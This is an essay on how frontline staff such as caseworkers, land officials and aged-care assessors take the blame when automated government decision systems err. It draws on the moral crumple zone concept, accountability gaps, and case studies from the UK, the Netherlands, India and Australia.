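# Frontline Staff and Automated Decisions: Who Is Blamed When the System Fails

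## Who stands between an automated decision and the people it affects

Government agencies, insurers and other large organisations use software to settle questions that officials and clerks once settled by hand, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a person owes, or whether a policy covers a treatment. An automated decision is an outcome that a computer system produces or largely determines by applying rules or statistical models to data about a person. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the vendor that built it. Frontline staff usually still stand between the system and the people it affects. They include caseworkers, land officials, claims reviewers, assessors and others who operate the system or deliver its results. When a result is wrong, they are the people the applicant can find. Whether they had any power over the result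 depends on how the deployer has divided the work.

### A refused claim

Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, runs almost entirely through an online account. Raso and Adelmant describe the stages of a claim in *Bureaucracy*. An imagined claimant who goes through these stages meets very few of the people who shape her case.

The claimant begins with an online form and an online identity check. Parliament and ministers set the conditions for the benefit, and the form's designers decided which questions to ask and which answers to offer. If none of the preset answers fits her circumstances, there is no official to tell. Once her account is active, she gets a to-do list with an instruction to book an interview. There she meets a caseworker in person for the first time, but the caseworker did not write the conditions or the form.

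Software then works out the award from wage figures that employers send to the tax office. Suppose her employer has reported a wage that she never earned, high enough to reduce her award to nothing. The refusal arrives in her online journal, a message board that is her main channel to the agency. Messages there come from the software, service-centre staff around the country and her caseworker. She asks the caseworker to correct the wage, but agency staff cannot change figures that employers report. She is also unlikely to get a good explanation. According to Raso and Adelmant, agency staff generally do not understand how the system calculates payments, and describe their training for the digital service as inadequate.

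The claimant's remaining option is to complain. A more senior official can review the decision, and a court or tribunal can then examine it, though the claimant typically has to name a department or a high-ranking official as responsible. Raso and Adelmant point out that the contractors who design and maintain such software are too far removed from the agency for an internal review to reach them. The employer, who could correct the figure, has no part in the proceedings. The only person involved in the refusal whom the claimant has met is the caseworker, who did not choose the rules and could not change the figures.

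### Feeding, approving and delivering

Frontline staff can work with an automated system in three ways. Some enter the facts of a case or choose its category. Some approve the system's recommendations, which take effect only if they agree, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. Others deliver a result the system has already determined, explain it or take complaints about it. One employee can do more than one of these jobs. Universal Credit caseworkers, for example, enter information about some claimants and deliver results to others.

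A worker's position determines which errors they can catch. A clerk who enters data may spot a wrong date of birth but never see the result the software produces. An approver sees the result and can, at least in principle, override the system's recommendation. The person who delivers the result sees the harm most clearly, because the applicant describes it to them, but has the least power to repair it.

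The Dutch student-grants office passed through all three arrangements in about thirty years. It began as what Michael Lipsky (1980) called a street-level bureaucracy, an agency whose employees deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over how rules apply to particular cases. Lipsky argued that such employees in effect make public policy, because their routines determine how a law works in practice. According to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the Dutch officials knew most of their students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for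 his own education.

The office introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard information, so each automated step forced the office to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they rubber-stamped the computer's proposals, pressing a button to accept them without examining the case. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 removed this approval step. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. After a further reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data and dealt with the office through its help desk.

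Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage, in which officials work using screens and templates, a screen-level bureaucracy. In the final stage, the system-level bureaucracy, no employee handles an individual case unless somebody objects.

Dutch speeding fines went through the same change faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine with no human intervention. Neither the law nor the organisation allowed for a missing sign any longer. At first, the notices did not include the agency's telephone number.

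### Where the discretion went

On this account, discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into definitions, decision trees and links between databases. Their choices now affect thousands of people at once and can be wrong in law. The student-grants system, for example, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court rejected.

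In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that automation had advanced further. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014, and they settle some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. Officials handle the rest, largely cases that the system flags as possible fraud or cannot process. Agencies also reuse one another's data, mostly without checking its substance, so a mistake at one agency can lead to a wrong decision at another. Such mistakes are hard to correct. In the systems they studied, staff who retracted a coded decision could not delete it, only attach a note that it was inaccurate. Even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

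Frontline staff still have some power. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that officials in complex areas of law can influence an outcome through the way they enter the facts, and they cite earlier research in which inspectors behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws a general explanation from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who argued that rigid rules shift discretion to whatever remains uncertain. Crozier studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. The maintenance workers had the skills to repair the machines and could decide how and when to do so, which gave them leverage over everyone else. A clerk who decides how to enter an untidy case into a computer has similar power on a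 smaller scale.

The old discretion was not always worth keeping either, as the sewing and the car suggest. Bovens and Zouridis credit automation with removing the personal biases of the official who handles the file. They limit their claims to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

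Automation matters for blame mainly because the official who meets the applicant often no longer makes the decision. The system's designers never see individual cases, and applicants who want to know why they were refused still ask the official at the desk.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Her main cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, where investigators reconstructed events minute by minute. These reconstructions make it unusually easy to see the gap between what operators did and what they could have known.

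On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water to the steam generators while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Valves that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup water, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

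Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish notes that other facts received less attention. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the filter trouble behind the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and the workers who tested the valves had followed instructions that cut corners to save money. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design. Yet it also stated near the beginning of its report that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have remained a minor incident.

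Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without automatic protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air too steeply. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The aircraft's design then made his mistake harder to discover. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The sequence took four minutes and twenty seconds. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control and mentioned only much further down that Airbus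 already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish's general point is that the rules around such accidents place responsibility on the pilot. Designers, managers, regulators and software share control of a modern airliner, but American aviation law holds one person, the pilot in command, directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives that person final authority over it. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though research on human performance shows that people are bad at suddenly taking over in an emergency. If the handover goes badly, the software still counts as having worked, so the failure is treated as the pilot's.

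The crash that opens Elish's paper raised the same problem on a public road. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The next day, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. But in May, a preliminary report by federal investigators said that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking down, and police believed she was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three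 years of supervised probation.

Not every failure ends this way, and Elish gives her own counterexample. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while the screen showed that the patient had received none, so the technician would repeat the dose. Although the technician had entered the wrong commands, a *New York Times* headline attributed the accidents to a computer mistake, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer.

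Elish compares the Therac-25 accidents with Three Mile Island and Flight 447 to work out when to expect a moral crumple zone. People tend to blame operators straight after a highly publicised accident, but the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, whereas the Three Mile Island operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The Therac-25 also did not work as designed. The automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 mostly did, so it was easy to regard the machine as sound and the person as the defective part.

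In a benefits office, these conditions have opposing effects on who is blamed. A single wrong refusal seldom makes the news, and errors may build up for months before anyone outside notices. This resembles the Therac-25 case and ought to favour the staff. But a caseworker may well know that a result is wrong and have no authority to change it, while the software has done exactly what its designers specified. Elish's evidence cannot settle which effect is stronger, because it consists of a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, and she writes about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability. Experiments can measure how readily people blame the person over the machine.

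### Why nobody else comes forward

An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody who had real control over its cause has to answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make such gaps more common. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) restates the argument for systems that learn from data. The argument uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, under which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in what they did. Accountable people step forward and answer for the harm. Nissenbaum identified four barriers that stop people from doing so.

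One obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contributed to an outcome. The refused Universal Credit claim involved the employer, the tax office, the designers of the form and the managers of the department, and no single contribution looks decisive. Bugs also obscure responsibility, because if developers treat software errors as unavoidable, a harmful defect looks like bad luck rather than someone's fault. Blaming the computer, as in "the system refused it", hides the people who could answer for the decision. Another obstacle is ownership without liability, as when a software company's terms of service disclaim responsibility for a product it owns.

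Elish's concept describes who absorbs the responsibility once a gap exists, and she says explicitly that it does not explain why these gaps arise. The barriers explain why designers, managers and vendors stay silent, while the moral crumple zone is the operator who stands closest when the public wants an answer. A gap can also exist without the operator absorbing the responsibility. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example of many hands, because so many programmers and executives had taken part that the responsibility of key individuals disappeared from view. In that case, responsibility fell on the manufacturer as a company rather than on the technicians.

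Closeness matters so much because accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. Cooper and colleagues take this definition from Bovens's later work. A caseworker faces such forums all day, starting with the applicant and the line manager, while a contractor who wrote part of the payment software may never face one.

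Staff can exploit the gap as well as suffer from it. Raso and Adelmant observe that when decision-making is spread across many people and systems, officials can shift responsibility to managers, technicians, software and databases, and so play down their own part. When an official says that the computer decided, the applicant cannot tell whether this is true or the official is covering up a careless entry.

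### A test for misplaced blame

Operators do make mistakes, so they are not purely victims. Elish accepts that the Three Mile Island staff made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), one Therac-25 operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, and she failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient.

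An operator's error can be real and still account for only part of the harm, so proving the error does not settle how much blame the operator deserves. The Therac-25 operator was careless about a warning, but the people who built the machine had taught her to be, because it issued constant warnings that were mostly harmless.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could foresee the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. Each condition raises a question about frontline staff.

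1. What did the person know? This includes what a competent employee with the same training and the same screen should have noticed. The Three Mile Island operators were looking at a tank that misled them about the water level, and their decision to stop the pumps has to be judged against that reading. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for, complicates the answer without removing the duty to look.

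2. What could the person change? Only powers that the person could use in time should count. Operators of the Patriot missile system, as Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in the system. They had a veto in the same sense that the Dutch grants official had a button.

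3. What would refusing have cost? Philosophers excuse people who acted under coercion. Employees seldom face coercion in that strict sense, but they may face a missed target, a reprimand or dismissal, and it seems reasonable for blame to shrink as the price of refusal rises. The price does not have to be official. Elish mentions a management climate at Three Mile Island that may have held back operators with safety concerns.

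On the second question, the Universal Credit caseworker is not to blame. She may know that the wage is wrong, but she cannot change it, and refusing to pass on the bad news would only leave the claimant uninformed. She can still deserve criticism for something smaller, such as not telling the claimant where the figure came from. It is unclear whether the Dutch official at his button is to blame, because that depends on whether he had the time and information to spot a bad proposal and on what happened to officials who rejected too many.

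The Uber safety driver is more to blame. She knew that her job was to watch the road, she had a brake pedal, and nothing in the published account suggests that she would have lost anything by watching. But the same questions apply to the people who let the car run with the Volvo's automatic braking inactive and relied on a human to intervene at the last second, a task that decades of research had shown people perform badly. They could have known this and changed the arrangement, though the test programme would have been slower or more expensive. The driver deserved some blame, but she was the only person to face criminal charges.

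The same test needs to apply to the people at the top of public agencies. Zouridis and colleagues point out that a new application or a new link between databases still requires a decision by a minister or a senior manager, however little they understand of the code. Because they approved the system, the test has to cover what they knew, what they could have changed and what consequences they would have faced for refusing.

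## How fixed procedures stop staff from correcting errors: land records and care assessments

Designers usually decide what frontline staff can change long before a case arrives, when they draw up forms, databases and user permissions. These determine which facts the organisation can record and which employees can alter them. Procedural rigidity is a procedure's inability to accept facts, corrections or exceptions that its designers did not provide for.

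A procedure can be rigid even without a computer. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu whose husband had disappeared. She wanted the card that gives widows access to benefits, but she needed a death certificate to get it, and nobody knew whether her husband was dead. The head of the district administration repeatedly refused her and other women in similar circumstances. An official with a paper file could at least have chosen to accept some other document, but software can remove that option.

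### How a procedure becomes rigid

Dharani, an online land register that another southern Indian state, Telangana, introduced in 2020, provides examples of most of the stages.

Required fields are often the first source of rigidity. If a form will not save until every box is filled in, a clerk cannot record that a fact is unknown or disputed, and has to guess or send the applicant away.

Drop-down menus limit clerks further, because they can choose only among situations the designer foresaw and can't add a note in the margin as they could in a paper register. A counsellor at a district office told the People's Archive of Rural India, a journalism website, that Dharani gave little or no opportunity to correct errors manually. For assigned land, which a family may inherit but not sell, the only option was to change the successor's name, even if something else in the entry was wrong.

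Telangana Today's *Provision to correct errors on Dharani soon* (2022) reported that a committee of Telangana ministers met in January 2022 and discussed parcels that Dharani had listed under the wrong type of land and automatically locked. Such locks protect true entries from corrupt clerks, but they also prevent honest clerks from correcting false ones. The remedy was a new software module, so even a senior official who agreed with the landholder had to wait for programmers.

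Other offices import the data. An office that pays people according to another office's register can see the effect of an error but has no access to its cause. The Universal Credit caseworker could not change a wage that had come from the tax office, and Indian farmers met the same problem as recipients. Rangayya, aged 67, had received three instalments of 25,000 rupees each from Rythu Bandhu, a state payment to farmers. The payments stopped once his land was on Dharani. He told the People's Archive of Rural India that no officer would give him a clear answer, probably because the officers did not know it themselves.

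The last stage is deciding who can make corrections. For several years, only the District Collector, who runs a whole district, could make many of the corrections that landholders wanted on Dharani.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own. Required fields prevent half-finished applications, and limiting editing rights to a few people makes fraud easier to trace. But an employee who hears a complaint at the end of this sequence can do little except forward it.

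### Why explanations and human review were not enough

Policymakers often propose two safeguards for people who receive a bad automated decision: an explanation and a person who can review the case. Karusala and colleagues examined what people need to fight a refusal. They deliberately studied public services that did not yet run on algorithms but where governments might introduce them. Their study therefore tests whether the two safeguards work under ordinary conditions, but it provides no direct evidence of how staff behave around an automated system.

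In July 2023 Karusala spoke with members of the Irula, an Indigenous people who often own no land, in a mostly rural area near Chennai. An Irula family needs a *patta*, or land deed, before it can build a house on a site. She held group interviews with 20 applicants, 18 of them women, in three villages. She also interviewed two coordinators and a lawyer from a local non-governmental organisation (NGO), and six officials and elected leaders. From April to June that year, she and Upadhyay interviewed 15 people about subsidised housing in two cities near Boston: six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four employees of the housing authorities.

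The NGO arranged most of the Indian meetings and supplied the Tamil translator, and recruitment in Boston began with lawyers and case managers. The researchers therefore probably met more people who had received expert help than a random sample would have included. This matters because their main conclusion is that such help is essential.

One of the Boston applicants, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed successfully after the housing authority refused her priority status. When the researchers asked whether she knew why she had been refused, she said that she still did not understand. Her case manager did understand, and guided her through the appeal. Other applicants knew the relevant facts but not how to use them in a legal argument. The law does not require tenants to use the phrase "reasonable accommodation", but a lawyer explained that agencies did not always give further help to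 tenants who described a disability without using it.

In India, the real reason for refusing a land application could be something the applicant had no power to change. The elected village leader had to sign each application and might prefer to use the site for a wedding hall. The NGO's lawyer also said that leaders from dominant castes did not want Irula families to have permanent homes, because the leaders needed their labour. Computer scientists have designed explanations that tell refused applicants what would have to change for them to be accepted, such as a higher income on a loan application. These explanations assume that the original decision was correct, so they would not help an applicant whose village leader did not want her to have a permanent home.

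Human review did not fix this, because people already reviewed every application and some of them caused the problem. Officials commonly demanded bribes just to acknowledge an application, especially when a family applied without the NGO. Some claimed that an application had never arrived, and busy officers forgot about others. The coordinators therefore kept dated copies and asked the officer to sign the copy at each follow-up meeting. They also took a 45-minute bus ride to the Collector's office, where he received petitions on Mondays with his subordinates present. During one visit, the Collector called an officer forward and, in front of everyone, told him to oversee the application.

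The Boston authorities were more responsive and held formal appeal hearings, but applicants first had to get a hearing, and they generally had ten days to answer a letter. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about a decade discovered that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply. One lawyer thought that even at a hearing, officers might presume that the housing authority had no reason to misstate the facts, whereas the tenant stood to lose a home. A hearing officer disagreed and said she decided cases on their legal basis. The woman from El Salvador had won her appeal but said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody.

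The Tamil Nadu widows eventually went to the Collector's office as a group and attracted press attention, and the Collector gave them their cards immediately. Apparently, he could have made the exception during his earlier reviews but had no reason to. Authority to correct an error does little for applicants if no one uses it.

### Telangana's land register

Lost applications and demands for bribes are a strong reason to remove local officials' control over land records. South First's *Dharani portal of Telangana* explains that the state government intended Dharani to end land-grabbing and disputes over ownership and boundaries. The reform also gave tahsildars, the revenue officers responsible for a group of villages, the job of registering farmland sales. Landholders then dealt with them at the counter, but the tahsildars could not correct much of the information on the screen.

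In *Khammam*, a report on the portal's first days, a tahsildar told Edwin (2020) that problems arose only when applicants made mistakes in booking an appointment. The tahsildar was blaming the public, but booking mistakes could not account for errors that were already in the data when the old records moved to the portal.

In one such dispute, a woman bought farmland under two registered deeds in 2000 and received an official passbook in her name. After Dharani came into use, a new passbook listed the plot as assigned land (Telangana High Court, 2026). Holders of assigned land have no right to sell it, so her deeds would be worth little if the new listing were correct. She asked for a correction, but the District Collector refused in December 2022, relying on reports from his subordinates, according to the copy of the judgment held by the Kerala Law Academy. Three years later, a judge dismissed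 her challenge because the revenue records described the plot as government-assigned land and her only evidence against them was her sale deeds. She appealed.

The portal may have been right and her old passbook wrong. A complaint does not prove an error, and some corrections do need an inquiry. The case also shows that local staff are not always powerless. The officials below the Collector could not change the entry, but he based his refusal on what they reported. Employees who decide a case in practice this way share responsibility for the result, even though somebody else signs it.

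Local offices also no longer held some paper records. In another case, a tahsildar told the Telangana High Court in written instructions that buyers kept the original deeds, that scanned copies were uploaded to the Dharani portal, and that the office kept no copies of its own. The law defined a certified copy as one taken from the portal, and the court held that officials could not refuse to issue one.

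When A. Revanth Reddy, then chief minister, ordered the Collectors to clear pending grievances by the end of June, 13,600 applications were waiting in Khammam district and 14,381 in neighbouring Bhadradri. Only Collectors had the power to make the corrections, and each district has one Collector, so nearly 28,000 cases depended on two people. The Hans India's *Revenue department scrambles to resolve Dharani issues* reports that the state would give these powers, and the log-in needed to use them, to tahsildars and to the revenue divisional officers one rank above them. Landholders had already been visiting these officials.

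Telangana replaced Dharani with a new register, Bhu Bharati, under a 2025 Act. The Act, as published on the legal database Legitquest, keeps the tahsildar as registrar of farmland. According to *ROR Correction in Telangana*, an unofficial guide from the land business 1acre, the law gave landholders one year, ending on 13 April 2026, to have errors corrected by the tahsildar. Entries then became final unless the landholder appealed to the revenue divisional officer and then to the Collector. If the guide is right, tahsildars could correct inherited errors for only a year and have since gone back to sending people elsewhere.

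Nobody appears to have surveyed landholders about whom they blamed, and individual accounts differ. Rangayya was frustrated with the officers but thought they were as puzzled as he was. Another landholder, in a judgment on the database Indian Kanoon, accused his tahsildar of using power arbitrarily after a digital passbook showed the wrong status for his land. He went to court three days after complaining. The judge did not regard three days of inaction as serious negligence and told him that, if his claim was valid, he could apply for a correction through the Dharani portal. Land disputes in India proceed against named officials, so a petition is weak evidence of whom a landholder really blames. South First describes Dharani as ammunition for the opposition, which suggests that some people also blamed the government.

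### Aged-care assessors who may not change the result

In Australia, staff who assess older people for help at home cannot change the results that algorithms produce from their assessments. The government's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as personal care and cleaning. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level from one to eight, and another determines how urgently the person should receive support. Funding ranges from A$10,731 a year at the lowest level to A$78,106 at the highest, and an error of one level can cost someone between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

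Assessors had expected to have the final say over the tool's result. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that official guidance from May 2025 explicitly allowed them to accept or adjust it. Yet *What are human assessors good for*, published in The Medical Republic, reports that officials later told a Senate inquiry the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If both accounts are accurate, the department was still telling staff they could override the tool about a year after the government had decided against it.

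The change appears in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing notes that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. A notice drafted in October 2025 for the new assessment manual allowed overrides only for certain short-term services and for residential care. It instructed assessors not to use the override to change a person's ongoing home-support classification, for example from level 3 to level 4. Staff therefore could not use the override for the decisions that attracted most complaints.

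According to the department's notes, an "assessment delegate", an official with delegated legal authority, decides the classification but must use the method in the rules, which is the algorithm. The delegate's position resembles that of the Dutch grants official who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, except that the Dutch official could formally have declined. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in October 2026 that assessors had no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

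The department defends the restriction mainly on grounds of consistency, arguing in its briefing notes that people with the same needs should receive the same funding wherever they live. The algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial. In the department's view, assessors still matter because they use clinical judgement when they fill in the questionnaire and choose among 11 clinically validated tests.

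An independent review of the trial data, included in the released documents, gives this argument limited support. The consultancy Taylor Fry judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding directly, and treated the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as an important condition of its opinion. Its remit did not include judging whether the system performed well enough to remove that person. Taylor Fry also found that assessors used the cognitive tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

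In February 2026, independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, what the assessors were for. Rae replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors' input but relied on them to record their advice first, as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Workers disputed his account, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). Senator David Pocock later asked officials what the point of assessors was if they could not override the result.

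If the algorithm only processes what assessors enter, as Rae's answer implies, a wrong result suggests that somebody entered something wrong. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department took this position, and accuses it of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blaming them for those mistakes. This is a trade publication's hostile summary, but the arrangement still has the main features of a moral crumple zone: the assessor is the person the applicant has spoken to, and the official defence of the system depends on the quality of the assessor's work.

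That defence would be fair for some errors. An assessor who skips a memory test for a confused applicant has contributed to a low award and could have acted differently. But if the answers are accurate and the formula gives them too little weight, the defence fails, and the assessor is no more to blame than the Universal Credit caseworker was. Unless the department can tell the two kinds of error apart, it cannot reasonably attribute a bad result to either the assessor or the formula.

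The government made several changes during 2026, but none restored the override. By June it was planning to let assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers, which sector experts called a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing can correct wrong answers but not a faulty formula. It may even create a false record, because an assessor who thinks the result is too low can change it only by changing the answers. The file would then present a defect in the algorithm as a correction of the assessor's own work.

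In July the department announced that assessors could send it decisions that appeared wrong, but the Ombudsman doubted this would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. A separate review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, had introduced a bill to bring back the override.

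The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and may still not understand the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. In November a Senate committee urged an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

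Anderson did not examine the algorithm's clinical accuracy or estimate its error rate, as EconoTimes notes. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, but some of them may be mistaken, and others with a bad result may never complain. One family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Her case shows why an override might matter, but one case can't establish how many assessments need one. A second independent review, due in the first half of 2027, will examine the classification and priority rules.

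### Repair work

Staff who cannot correct a system often work around it through repair work, which is extra and often unrecorded labour. A housing-authority employee near Boston told Karusala and Upadhyay that if an applicant's address was a homeless shelter, where people seldom check their post, she waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal. If she knew from meeting an applicant that the person did not speak English, she added a translation from Google Translate. Neither habit was part of the procedure, and the second could help only applicants she had met.

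Child-welfare agencies use algorithms to assess the risk of child abuse and the stability of a child's placement (Saxena and Badillo-Urquiola, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, 2021). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of ethnographic research at one such agency, where caseworkers collected information about families and fed it into the algorithms. When the tools worked badly, caseworkers had to restore the disrupted process themselves, with little time and under pressure from the organisation. The paper calls the damage a process-oriented harm because it affects the fairness and reliability of decision-making even where nobody can point to a particular wrong outcome.

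Karusala and colleagues also review other studies of this labour. Nielsen and colleagues found that caseworkers could counter or add to the data that a system held about their clients, which affected how the cases ended. In homeless services, Kuo and colleagues found that staff had to advocate a great deal to get clients help without the algorithm's support, and that agencies discouraged them from leaving the assessment unused. Senior officials make repairs too, and researchers call it "patching" when they repeatedly alter a system to fix problems in how it works. Telangana's new modules and extra log-ins fit that description.

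The two kinds of repair affect responsibility differently. A patch from the top leaves an official record that something was broken, but a caseworker's private workaround usually does not. It also hides the fault from managers, who see an acceptable outcome and have no reason to change the software. If the workaround later goes wrong, the caseworker has broken the procedure and has nothing in writing to show why. People outside the organisation also do some of the work. The Indian coordinators sometimes held several follow-up meetings every week or two about applications that officials should have processed unprompted.

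This work can be stressful, and some writers say that frontline staff suffer moral injury. The term, which comes from research on soldiers, means lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. An assessor might suffer it if she has to give a frail person a level of support she considers unsafe. But disliking a system, being exhausted and suffering moral injury are different, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

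The Australian evidence on staff consists mostly of statements. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the assessment tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become. HelloCare (2026) reports that she regarded the final system as a betrayal of the group's intentions. She was speaking as a designer rather than as someone who delivers the results. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department acknowledged that assessors were under a lot of pressure, which it attributed to learning the reforms while keeping assessments moving. The backlog was an obvious source of that pressure. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

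Interviews and ethnographies can show that staff are angry or overworked, and why, but not how many have become ill. To measure distress, researchers would need to give a standard questionnaire to a representative group of assessors. To show moral injury, they would also need to separate the effect of delivering decisions that staff believe are wrong from the effect of heavy caseloads, perhaps by comparing assessors who can override a result with those who can't. The claim that the assessment tool morally injures staff has not yet met that standard, but the distress people describe deserves attention regardless.

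### The case for rigidity

The bribes in Tamil Nadu are the most direct argument for limiting what frontline staff can change, because an official who can correct an entry can also charge for the correction. The NGO's coordinators used signed photocopies to prevent officers from denying that an application had arrived. An online application with an automatic date does the same at no cost. Irula families whose village leader punished them for not supporting him in an election would have been better off under a rule that he could not override.

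Flexibility can also favour people who already have an advantage. A Boston case manager said the housing authority became more flexible about deadlines once a lawyer was involved. If Australian assessors could override results freely, articulate applicants with persistent children might get more overrides than people who live alone. Support at Home has limited funds, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, so a generous override for one applicant could make another wait longer.

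These arguments are good reasons to apply the same rule to everyone, but weaker reasons to make a wrong result impossible to correct. The same formula can give two people with the same needs different levels of support if the facts entered about them differ. The Ombudsman found that the Australian department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that a quarter of assessments take place by telephone.

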